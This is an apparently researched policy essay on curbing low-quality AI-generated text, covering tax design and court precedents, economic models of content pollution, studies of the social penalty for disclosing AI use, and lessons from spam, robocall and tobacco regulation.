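A tax authority needs a more exact definition of slop than an advertiser does. An advertiser can stop buying ads on a site on mere suspicion, because no site is entitled to its business, but a government must be able to defend each tax bill in court. TAG's definition depends on originality and value to an audience, and inspectors could easily disagree about either. If the tax applied only to generated text, publishers would claim that people had written theirs, and inspectors would need detectors to check. Taxing all text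 would avoid that problem, but newspapers would have to pay the tax too.

American courts would probably scrutinize either version closely. A levy on volume with a free allowance resembles a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The Supreme Court struck that tax down in 1983, partly because it singled out the press and an exemption left a few large papers paying most of it. A levy on poor content resembles an Arkansas sales tax that covered general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals. The Court rejected that tax in 1987 because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether it owed tax.

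It is also unclear who should pay. RightsTech asks whether OpenAI should pay for everything that other companies' products generate with its models, or share the bill with them. Taxing the provider is simplest, since there are few providers and they already count tokens to bill their customers. But only the deployer knows which text will be published, and the deployer may be one of thousands of anonymous site owners.

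Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes. This is especially easy for text, because a content farm can download a model and run it in any country. A government could tax text according to where its readers live, but it would still have to collect the tax from foreign publishers. Advertisers are easier to tax, since many have offices in the countries where they sell. A tax on their spending could therefore cover ads on foreign content farms, though it would also apply to newspaper ads unless somebody drew up a list of farms.

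Governments have shown more interest in other taxes on AI than in a charge on publishing generated text. The American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe mostly concern shares in large AI companies, contributions from technology firms and the electricity that data centres use.

### Why one instrument may not be enough

In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that a tax alone cannot fix the market for information. They assume that content is either good or poor, that producers and a single dominant platform maximise profit, and that readers see only an unreliable sign of quality unless they pay to check. Their most important assumption is that AI can easily replace people in making poor content but mainly helps them in making good content.

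Cheaper AI lowers the cost of poor content more, in percentage terms, than the cost of good content. Suppose a poor article costs $1, of which 80 cents pays for AI, and a good one costs $100, of which $10 pays for AI. If the price of AI halves, the poor article costs 60 cents, a fall of 40%, while the good one costs $95, a fall of 5%. This difference grows as producers of poor articles replace their remaining workers with AI, which producers of good articles cannot do.

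The model contains three market failures, and Zhang and Zhang match each with a remedy.

| What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Producers of poor content ignore the harm it does to readers and to public trust | A tax on each piece of poor content |
| The platform earns money from attention, so it removes too little poor content and promotes too much | A legal duty to consider users' welfare as well as profit |
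| Readers check too little, because each bears the full cost of checking while others share the benefit | Compulsory records of where content came from |

Zhang and Zhang prove that the three remedies together can produce the best possible outcome if the government has complete information and technology does not change. They acknowledge that neither condition holds, so they propose regularly adjusting the tax according to an index of pollution. The argument for using several remedies is still persuasive, because a tax on publishers gives a platform no reason to change what it recommends. But the tax requires somebody to identify poor content, which Zhang and Zhang assume is possible.

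Their simulation, with 100 producers and 300 consumers, gives the combined approach only modest support. A combined policy raised welfare by 2.3%, more than any other option they tried, but the share of poor content in what people saw fell only from 77.4% to 75.3%. Improving technology alone reduced it to 59.6%. They modeled the tax as a larger platform share of advertising revenue, which takes money from producers of good content as well as poor content. The simulation therefore didn't test the tax they recommend, and its parameters are not estimates from real platforms.

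Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, focus on volume instead. In this second model, the value that a consumer gets from an item is

**U = θ·Q − P − β·ln(1 + η·D)**

where Q is the item's quality, θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, and P is the price. The last term is the cost of congestion. D is the total amount of AI-generated content, β is how much the clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. Every consumer bears this cost, including those who buy only human work, but an AI producer ignores its own contribution to it.

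The ideal tax on one more AI-generated item equals the congestion it adds:

**τ = β·η / (1 + η·D)**

A flat licence fee would not have the same effect, because a producer that has paid it can generate more at no extra charge. Pepi's levy has the same weakness. Under the formula, the tax falls as D rises, because the model rests on the assumption that one more item matters less in a market that is already crowded. If β is 2 and η is 1, the tax is 1 when D is 1 but only 0.2 when D is 9. In the first section's search example, however, every worthless article adds the same delay, so the tax would stay constant. A legislator would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth before setting a rate, but nobody appears to have measured this.

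The two models also differ on whether cheap AI does harm overall. In the 2025 model, it makes society worse off. In the main simulation of the 2026 model, total welfare more than triples, because the share of consumers who buy anything rises from about 14% to 48% once cheap content is available. Further growth in AI content reduces welfare only when people are very sensitive to clutter. The size of the gain depends on the chosen parameters, but the benefit is real. Someone who could never afford a translator or copywriter gains from cheap text, and a tax high enough to stop a content farm could also make that text too expensive for them.

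## Stigma and the norms of using AI to write

Even without a tax or a law, disapproval can discourage people from publishing generated text. People could in principle direct it at content farms and spare someone who needed a cheap translation, but much of it falls on people who admit to using AI, while anonymous publishers hardly feel it.

### How disapproval constrains people

A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to think badly of anyone who doesn't. It constrains someone only if others share the expectation, can see the breach and are willing to punish it, perhaps by taking their business elsewhere. This punishment is the social cost, s, in the publishing condition.

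McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2025. Viewers attacked it, partly because it was cynical about Christmas, and the company withdrew it. Coca-Cola had faced similar criticism for its AI-made Christmas advertisements in 2024 but used AI again the following year. Disapproval changes a company's behaviour only if the company loses more from it than it gains by using AI, which was apparently not the case for Coca-Cola.

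Some people will spend their own money to punish AI use. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, offered people a bonus of up to £1 for counting emojis in five picture grids. Some of these workers could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then gave 491 other people in Britain 40p each and told them how often a worker had pressed the button. They could spend this money to destroy the worker's bonus, at 5p for each penny spent, with no gain to themselves. On average they destroyed about 10% of the bonus if the worker had never used the LLM, and 36% if the worker had used it for all five grids.

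The workers had broken no rule, since the researchers had offered them the button. But half of the participants destroyed 20% or less of a full user's bonus, so a harsher minority pushed up the average. Counting emojis is also very different from writing, because the LLM's answer replaced all the effort in the task, while a writer who uses an LLM may still supply the ideas.

### What people mean by "slop"

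The usual insult for bad AI content is "slop", a word that once meant animal feed and refuse. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), people on forums such as 4chan used it in the 2010s for films and other culture they considered lazy, and later applied it to the output of AI image generators. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularise it in 2024. In June 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a definition that covers very low-quality online content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both chose "slop" as their 2025 word of the year.

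Under Cambridge's definition, slop must be bad but need not come from AI. Many people use the word differently. Li and Banks examined 516 Reddit posts and comments from January 2023 to October 2025 that contained the phrase "AI slop". They counted 108 complaints about visual flaws, 92 about cruelty and other immoral content, 43 about repetitive material flooding people's feeds, 39 about falsehoods, and 35 about a lack of human authorship or originality. They also counted 68 expressions of enjoyment. One person liked the message of an AI-generated image but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Some creators objected that people who used the word ignored the effort that went into their work.

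Most of these comments are about pictures and videos, and they come from forums where people often discuss slop, so the counts don't reliably show how common each complaint is among the public. But the comments do show that people disagree about whether the norm forbids poor quality, lack of effort, deceit or any use of AI, and each version would rule out different texts.

| Objection | A scholar's careful paper, translated by a chatbot | An accurate but useless filler article | A handwritten review of a product the writer never used |
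|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Lack of effort | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Deceit | Only if the scholar hides the chatbot's role | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Any use of AI | Yes | Yes | No |

Objecting to AI as such means condemning scholars who use it honestly while excusing people who write fake reviews without it. This objection is also the hardest for readers to apply, because they can judge quality from the text but usually can't tell who or what wrote it.

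### The disclosure penalty

Researchers have repeatedly measured a disclosure penalty, the loss of trust or esteem that people suffer when they say they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

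Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. A person whose secret is certain to come out therefore does better to confess.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied judgments of competence and effort in four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 1,215 people read about hypothetical employees who had help from AI, a colleague or no one, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. In another, 1,718 people chose between job candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Participants who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users were more likely to choose daily users.

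The penalty depends heavily on the task. In the last of the four experiments, it disappeared for digital work that suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that people criticised AI use much less for practical jobs such as writing code than for social tasks, where using AI made the user seem to care less. The two results are consistent if people see a sales email as a chore but expect a message of condolence to take effort.

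Even a little help from AI can count against a writer. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for messages written entirely by AI and for those it had helped to write. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found that disclosing AI use generally made authors seem less caring, competent and likeable.

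The penalty had not disappeared by 2026. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), showed 94 people a warehouse director's letter dismissing an employee. Those who learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted the director 0.46 standard deviations less, and a second experiment confirmed the pattern. The penalty may be unusually harsh in this case because most people would expect a manager to write such a letter personally.

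Schilke and Reimann's explanation suggests that the penalty may fade. Using ChatGPT made the director's way of working seem unusual, which made the director seem less committed and less authentic. They expect people to object less once AI use becomes routine. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) similarly argues that AI use reveals less about a colleague as the tools become standard.

Frequent AI users judged other users more gently in the experiments by Reif and colleagues and in the emoji experiment. If using AI makes people more lenient, the penalty should shrink as more people use it. But lenient people may simply have adopted AI first, and later adopters could remain harsh. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years to find out, and nobody appears to have done so.

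AI reviewers may apply different standards from people. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI systems that reviewed research papers did not mark down those whose authors disclosed AI assistance, but all of them did when the authors disclosed that AI had done all the work.

### Why hiding AI use pays

When a writer says nothing, readers have little to react to. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports no general loss of trust in posts that AI had altered when they carried no label. The risk of exposure gives writers some reason to be open, but hiding AI use still pays if

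**q·E < A**

where A is the trust a person loses by admitting it, E is the trust lost if somebody else reveals it, and q is the chance of that happening. Suppose that admitting AI use costs 16% of other people's trust, as it did for the professor. Even if exposure destroyed all trust, making E 100%, hiding it would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 16%. The calculation leaves out the writer's conscience and formal punishments such as dismissal, both of which make hiding less attractive.

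Lying about LLM use also paid in the emoji experiment. One group of workers reported their own use, and the people deciding on their bonuses could not check these reports. Workers who reported using the LLM for every grid lost 32.3% of their bonus on average, while those who reported never using it lost 11.5%. A heavy user could keep about 21p more of the £1 bonus by lying. Niszczota and Grützner emphasise that people distrusted claims of non-use, since workers whose non-use was visible lost only 9.7%. But that gap of less than two percentage points is far too small to remove the incentive to lie. Outside the laboratory, people can also say nothing about their use, which is easier than lying.

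Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025. All but one used LLMs. Seventeen described a stigma around using them, and 15 chose whom to tell about their use. One student compared a reputation for using ChatGPT to "a scarlet letter", because others might doubt that the ideas were the student's own. Another openly used a chatbot to translate in a bar but rarely mentioned using AI for research, partly because the lab group hardly discussed what was acceptable. Sixteen students described the lack of institutional policies as a problem.

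Interviews at one university can't show how common concealment is, but people in other jobs seem to expect the same reaction. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or ordinary software at work. The AI group expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to reveal which tool they had used.

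Concealment may also sustain the stigma. If careful users stay silent, other people hear mainly about the cases that went wrong, and AI use looks rarer and worse than it is. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust starts with the impression that AI use is unusual.

Employers and universities could make disclosure compulsory. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that if an organisation enforced the rule strictly, for example with detectors, people might comply for fear of being exposed. Detectors would raise q, but they could also flag honest writers by mistake. *Students’ intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* (2026) warns that compulsory declarations are not always truthful.

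The other option is to lower A. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (2026) recommends that firms tell staff what to disclose and assure them that managers will judge responsible disclosure fairly. A firm can make that promise for its own managers, but its clients may still react badly.

### Who pays and who escapes

A norm against using LLMs hurts people writing in a second language more, because they have more to gain from using one. Fifteen of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed spoke English as a foreign language, and nine of them defended LLMs as a way to compete on equal terms with native speakers. One had no writing tutor to check drafts, and another used an LLM for important emails because they feared being judged on their language.

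In the methods section of a paper, a doctoral student whose first language is Burmese described using ChatGPT and included screenshots. Some professors objected, and one who rejected any use of AI lost a place on the examining board. The student won the argument and began helping write the department's policy on AI. Few students would want to take that risk, especially if disclosing AI use could also lower their grades. *Students' intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* cites an earlier study in which graders gave second-language writing lower ratings when they knew about the AI use.

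Studies conflict on whether other groups face a larger penalty for using AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, asked 1,026 engineers to rate identical code. When the engineers believed its author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found a similar penalty for hypothetical employees of different ages, genders and occupations. The task could explain the difference, since code reviewers may already hold stereotypes about who is good at programming.

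Disabled writers who admit to using an LLM may seem lazy unless they also disclose their disability. Someone with dyslexia, for example, may have to reveal it to explain why they used an LLM, whereas a colleague who writes easily doesn't have to share anything so personal.

Stigma also affects people who never used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines suspicions of AI authorship in reviews on Amazon, where books carry no label showing whether AI wrote them. A reader can accuse any author of using AI, and the accusation is hard to disprove. The Caine Prize winner has publicly faced such an accusation.

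Content farms have much less to fear from stigma. If readers learn to despise a site, its owner can register a new web address. If this costs $10 and the old site had published 10,000 articles, the cost is a tenth of a cent per article, far below the 18 cents that would make the two-cent article in the first section unprofitable. The owner would also lose some search traffic until the new site became established, but nobody would think less of the owner personally.

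Disapproval can still hurt a content farm indirectly, through companies that have a reputation to protect. An advertiser that fears a boycott, for example, can stop paying for the farm's pages. Li and Banks found Reddit users blaming advertisers and technology executives for slop, cancelling subscriptions and urging one another to complain to platforms. A reader acting alone has little effect. Other users in the study tried to change their own feeds, some by clicking "not interested" hundreds of times or erasing years of viewing history, but they still saw slop.

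### Blaming carelessness and deceit

People could instead direct their disapproval at writers who don't check their work or who mislead readers. The Burmese-speaking student proposed such a rule for the department, under which people may use AI if they are open about how they used it, take responsibility for the whole result and can answer any question about it. This standard rules out submitting invented citations without ruling out the use of AI by second-language writers.

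Carelessness is often easier to see than AI use. In June 2026, a politician in New Brunswick, Canada, read aloud a chatbot's introduction to "a more natural, flowing version" of one section of a speech, then carried on. A video of the speech prompted calls for the politician to resign. Listeners could tell without a detector that the politician had not checked the text. Courts rely on similar embarrassment when they name lawyers who cite nonexistent cases.

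A norm against carelessness would also give people less reason to hide their AI use, since admitting it would no longer mean admitting to wrongdoing. It would do little to limit large volumes of accurate filler, because the publisher may have checked every fact. It also wouldn't satisfy people who care most about the writer's effort, such as a friend who receives a flawless AI-generated condolence letter and may still feel cheated.

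Deceit is harder to define when a writer doesn't mention using AI. Readers of a memoir probably assume that a person wrote it, so leaving out that AI generated it misleads them. Few readers of a washing machine manual care who wrote it, so the same omission rarely misleads anyone about something that matters to them. These assumptions will change as people get used to AI, and a norm against deceit would have to change with them. Readers and writers may disagree for years about which texts need a disclosure.

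### Certifying human writing

Some authors' organisations let writers advertise that they did not use AI. The US Authors Guild introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. To use the logo, an author signs a licence and declares that a person wrote the book's text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. Readers can look up certified books in a public register. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, backed by its legal control of the mark.

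An author who uses such a mark makes an explicit promise instead of staying silent, so breaking it plainly deceives readers. Economists would call the mark a signal, which is informative only if it costs dishonest people more to send than honest people. Suppose a false mark would earn an author an extra $400 and had a 5% chance of being exposed. The author would have a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost more than $8,000. An established novelist could easily lose that much in future sales and contracts. A seller who invents a new pen name for every generated book would lose almost nothing, so the certifier also needs to check applicants' identities.

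Certifying that a book was written without AI doesn't show that it is accurate or well written, since a person can also write filler by hand. A yes-or-no label also suits mixed work poorly, such as a novel that its author spent years writing and a model then translated. If certification became common, readers might suspect every uncertified book, including those by authors who used no AI and never applied.

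## What the fight against spam and robocalls shows

Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is the closest precedent for harmful generated text. Each extra message costs the sender almost nothing, the sender is usually anonymous, and the recipients bear most of the burden. Governments, email providers and banks have fought spam for more than two decades, and researchers have measured several of the results. Automated phone calls, or robocalls, have followed a similar course and already provide test cases for how the law treats AI-generated voices.

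### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely) that was already sending advertisements for an online pharmacy. The researchers changed the links in some of these emails to lead to a harmless copy of the shop, which took no money. Over 26 days, Storm tried to send almost 350 million of the altered emails. About 10,500 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something.

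Those orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million emails. At the going rate of about $80 per million, a merchant would have paid about $28,000 to have the emails sent. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably selling the pills themselves and sending the emails from computers that cost them very little. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have earned around $3.5 million a year. They warn against relying on this estimate because it is extrapolated from 28 sales.

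Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs outside the United States. The filler article in the first section does about $42 of harm per dollar of revenue, if an hour of readers' time is worth $10.

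### What the CAN-SPAM Act achieved

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. It allowed companies to email strangers but required them to identify themselves accurately, write honest subject lines, label advertisements, give a postal address and offer a working way to opt out.

Most spammers ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. A researcher examined 1,133 unsolicited commercial emails from June 2004 and found that only 14.3% had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. Two years later, only 5.7% of 801 emails had all three. The emails came from a handful of inboxes, but compliance was also low in a much larger sample. MX Logic, a company that sold spam filters, checked 10,000 emails a week in 2004 and found monthly compliance rates between 0.54% and 7%, according to iTnews' *Spam proliferates despite year-old CAN-SPAM Act*.

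By contrast, the FTC found that 89% of the established online retailers it studied honoured opt-out requests, the trade publication Chief Marketer reported. In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC judged the law a success because many legitimate marketers had adopted its rules and because authorities and internet companies had used it to bring more than 50 cases. But the FTC credited better filtering technology for the fall in spam reaching inboxes, and noted that spammers still hid behind false registration details.

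Congress had also asked the FTC to plan a do-not-email register, modelled on the popular do-not-call register for telemarketing. Six months after the do-not-call register opened, 92% of those who had signed up reported fewer calls. The FTC (2004) nevertheless advised against an email version. Nobody could enforce it while senders could hide their identity, and spammers could use it as a directory of valid addresses, so people who registered might receive more spam. The FTC wanted email providers to develop a way to authenticate senders first.

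The FTC also advised against requiring "ADV:" in the subject line of unsolicited email advertisements. In its report, the agency reasoned that honest companies would add the label but outlaw spammers would not, so filtering out labelled email would remove the honest advertisements and let the outlaws' spam through. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented because some people would like to filter out honest advertisements too.

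Both arguments apply to labels on generated text. A search engine that demoted every labelled article would mainly hurt publishers who obey the law, although some readers might still want that option.

### Filters and the McColo shutdown

Email providers reduced the spam people saw by filtering messages based on their wording and where they came from. Of roughly 40,900 computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blocklist of known spam sources. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy emails, and popular webmail services filtered out most of those they received. Like a platform's limit on volume, these filters worked without determining whether a person or a program had written a message.

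Filtering did not stop spammers from sending. Spam made up 80% to 90% of all email in the years before 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Kanich and colleagues explain that blocklists drove spammers to send through other people's infected computers, and filters that examined wording led them to vary each message and send more. If a filter improves from blocking 90% of spam to blocking 99%, a spammer has to send 100 emails instead of ten to get one through, and at $80 per million emails, the extra 90 cost less than a cent.

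Content farms would find it harder to make up for lost readers by publishing more. The generated article in the first section costs two cents, 250 times as much as a spam email. If a search engine cuts a farm's audience by 99%, each article loses money, so publishing more of them doesn't help. Filtering could therefore discourage content farms as well as hide their work, unless generating an article becomes much cheaper.

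Another approach was to attack the spammers' infrastructure. In November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, after a *Washington Post* reporter showed them evidence of what it hosted. McColo's customers had used its servers to control several large botnets, which are networks of infected computers, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. But the computers were still infected, and the operators only needed to find new servers to control them. By late March 2009, spam had returned to its earlier volume, according to Google.

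Four months of reduced spam was a good result for a few phone calls. The same approach would probably achieve less against generated text, because a content farm can use an ordinary web host and any of dozens of models, so it depends less on any single company's servers than the botnets did on McColo's.

### Cutting off card payments

Spammers could easily replace a server or web address, but they also needed a way to take customers' money. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) describe in *Priceless* how an "affiliate programme" ran the online shop and shipped the pills or counterfeit software, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission of about 40%. Nearly all customers paid by card, so the programme needed a bank willing to process the payments.

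Few banks would handle payments for goods advertised in spam. In a study published in 2011, researchers bought such goods and traced the payments. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam they examined. Sellers can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. The old bank may also keep hundreds of thousands of dollars that it held back to cover refunds and fines.

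Companies whose products were being counterfeited began to exploit this weakness. They bought a fake, identified the seller's bank from the payment and complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 affiliate programmes for two years by placing orders. When a programme stopped using a merchant account (the bank account that receives card payments), they recorded what happened to the next order.

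| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through at a new bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints were clearly associated with a change of bank. Software sellers were the only group whose orders failed more often after a complaint, and that result rests on six of 16 accounts. Better evidence comes from late 2011, when one large software company complained about every programme selling counterfeits of its products and pursued each new account those programmes opened. Several programmes told their spammers that they were closing, and a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all of them had closed.

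Two software programmes survived by dropping only that company's products, since it could not complain about counterfeits of other companies' goods. The pharmacies faced less systematic pressure, and some avoided it by selling generic drugs instead of Viagra, which left the brand's owner no grounds to complain. Many disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Others demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, but this also drove away customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

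Spam's share of email first showed signs of falling in 2012. The pressure on banks may have contributed, but companies and police had also shut down several large botnets by then, so the effect of that pressure is hard to measure.

### Why email has no postage

Spam earned so little per message that even a tiny charge for each email could have made it unprofitable. A fee of one hundredth of a cent would have added $35,000 to the cost of the Storm botnet's 350 million emails, which brought in less than $3,000. Someone who sends 30 emails a day would pay about $1.10 a year.

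Economists and computer scientists proposed many ways to charge senders for email. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested that, instead of paying money, the sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take computing time. None of these schemes became a general requirement, partly because email has no central operator that could collect a fee. A provider that rejected unpaid messages on its own would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail to its customers. Spammers could also have used botnets, leaving the owners of the infected computers to pay the fees or supply the computing power. Charities and discussion groups that email thousands of willing subscribers would have faced large bills.

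AOL and Yahoo announced an optional version in 2006, in which companies could pay up to a cent per message for guaranteed delivery. Campaigners objected that it would create a two-tier system. It also didn't deter ordinary spam, because senders could still choose not to pay. The charge for posts on a single platform described earlier would be easier to introduce because the platform controls its own service, though stolen accounts could cause some of the same problems as botnets.

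### Robocalls and the fake Biden voice

The do-not-call register worked well at first because most telemarketers were identifiable companies that paid for every call. Internet calling then made calls almost free and let callers display a false number (spoofing). Telephone companies had to solve the same authentication problem that the FTC had identified for email.

The TRACED Act of 2019 required US phone companies to authenticate caller ID. The company where a call starts now attaches a digital signature showing how much it knows about the caller. At the highest level, the company vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer has a right to use the number. Large companies had to adopt the system by the end of June 2021. But the system doesn't work on older parts of the network, and a signature can't show whether a call is honest, because a fraudster can rent a real number and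 get a valid signature.

The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls, such as pharmacy reminders. By its count, scam and telemarketing calls rose from about 2.1 billion a month in 2024 to about 2.6 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025. Authentication may have prevented a larger increase, but unwanted calls are still common.

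In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. They displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic Party official, and Lingo Telecom, which put them on the network, had given them the highest level of signature.

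The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, responded within three weeks. It ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that already banned most calls using artificial or prerecorded voices without the recipient's consent. The ruling was much quicker than passing a new law, and it covers both honest and deceptive calls, so nobody has to prove that a voice misled anyone.

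Punishing the people responsible was harder. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for spoofing the number, not for using AI. In 2025, after a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges over the calls, Kramer said they would not pay the fine. The FCC does not appear to have announced any payment since. It can't seize the money itself and depends on the Justice Department to sue for it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

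An announced fine can therefore be much larger than L in the publishing condition. Lingo paid because it had a business and a licence to protect, so fines on intermediaries are more likely to deter.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Payment was a weak point for spammers because they had to sell something. Someone who posts fake reviews for a shop has a similar weak point, since the shop needs a way to take customers' money. A content farm's readers buy nothing from it, so the nearest equivalent to the spammer's bank is the company that places advertisements on its pages. That company can also cut the farm off, but it has less reason to, because readers don't demand refunds and brand owners aren't complaining. Propagandists may not need revenue at all.

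Spam filters also had the support of the people they protected. Most recipients disliked spam and could report it with one click, which gave providers millions of free judgements to learn from. But Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that a significant number of people want to receive honest commercial spam. Some recipients also bought the pills that spam advertised.

Far more people may be content with generated text than with spam or robocalls. Someone who searches for a recipe and finds a usable one has no reason to report the page, even if a model wrote it and better recipes appear further down the results. A reader who believes a false political story may share it instead of reporting it. A platform that filters only what readers report will therefore miss text that deceives them, as well as filler that wastes too little of each person's time to annoy them.

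Mistakes are also harder to notice in search results than in email. Someone who expects an email can check the spam folder and move the message back to the inbox, which helps improve the filter. Readers have no such folder for articles that a search engine has wrongly ranked on the tenth page of results, so only the publisher is likely to notice.

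## What tobacco, plastic bags and product labels show

Generated text has more in common with cigarettes than with spam in one respect, because many people find it useful, while hardly anyone defends spam. Smoking was legal, popular and profitable when governments set out to reduce it. According to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, tobacco control broadened in the 1980s and especially the 1990s to combine smoking restrictions, advertising limits, legal challenges to the industry and higher taxes. Tobacco consumption per person in developed countries has fallen since the early 1980s. Plastic bags and product labels are narrower cases, so it is easier to see why a small charge or a notice did or did not change behaviour.

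### What a higher price does

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in demand divided by the percentage change in price. Bayly and Scollo report in *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* (2019) that tobacco in rich countries has an average elasticity of about −0.4. If a tax raises the price by 10%, consumption therefore falls by about 4%, for example from 100 million packs a year to 96 million. Roughly half of the fall comes from fewer people smoking, and half from the remaining smokers smoking less. Sales data from 98 countries give a similar elasticity of −0.44, though price had no significant effect in the African and South-East Asian regions.

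Young people respond two to three times as strongly to tobacco prices as older smokers, partly because they have less money and are less addicted. People on low incomes also tend to respond more than richer people in the same country. This makes a tobacco tax more useful than it appears from the average response, since many smokers start as teenagers and about 90% of Australian smokers regret having started.

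A content farm would respond less gradually. A small charge would barely reduce its profit on a two-cent article, so it would publish as much as before. If the charge exceeded that profit, the farm would stop publishing all such articles.

### Law and disapproval working together

Tobacco tax increases usually coincide with other pressures against smoking. In *Price Isn't Everything*, Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) examined 150 changes in American states' cigarette taxes between 1989 and 2009. They measured smoking among pregnant women because birth certificates provide frequent and comparable figures for many states. Around the time of a tax increase, newspapers wrote more about cigarettes, and states spent more on anti-smoking work and adopted more bans on smoking in places such as restaurants. When Rees-Jones and Rozema accounted for these changes, the estimated effect of the tax itself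 fell by about half.

The timing also suggests that price was only part of the cause. Smoking declined gradually before the tax increase and did not drop sharply when legislators announced the increase or when it took effect. Pregnant women may pay more attention to health news than other smokers do, so halving every published elasticity would be a mistake. But some of the effect that economists attribute to cigarette prices probably comes from the public debate that precedes a tax.

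Smoke-free laws depend on other people even more than taxes do. After a restaurant ban, a diner who wanted a stranger to put out a cigarette could point to a rule instead of asking a favour, and the smoker had to go outside. With fewer people smoking indoors, the habit looked rarer, and voters who had grown used to clean air had more reason to support the next ban. The police seldom have to enforce such a law because anyone nearby can see and smell a breach, whereas readers get no such signal from generated text.

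*Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking* combined people's opinions about where smoking should be legal into an index of disapproval, and found that disapproval and price had similar and independent effects on consumption. If the average person's views moved close to those of Californians, cigarette consumption would fall by 15%, the same as after a $1.17 tax increase. However, a smoke-free law can change opinions about where people should smoke, so the index cannot fully separate disapproval from the effects of the law.

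*Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues, 2008) finds that, after accounting for anti-smoking sentiment in each state, price had only a weak and statistically insignificant influence on whether young people smoked, though it did affect how much young smokers consumed. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that young people respond most to price. One explanation is that states whose residents dislike smoking also tax it more, so a simple comparison of states attributes some of the effect of that dislike to the tax.

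### Advertising bans, warnings and lawsuits

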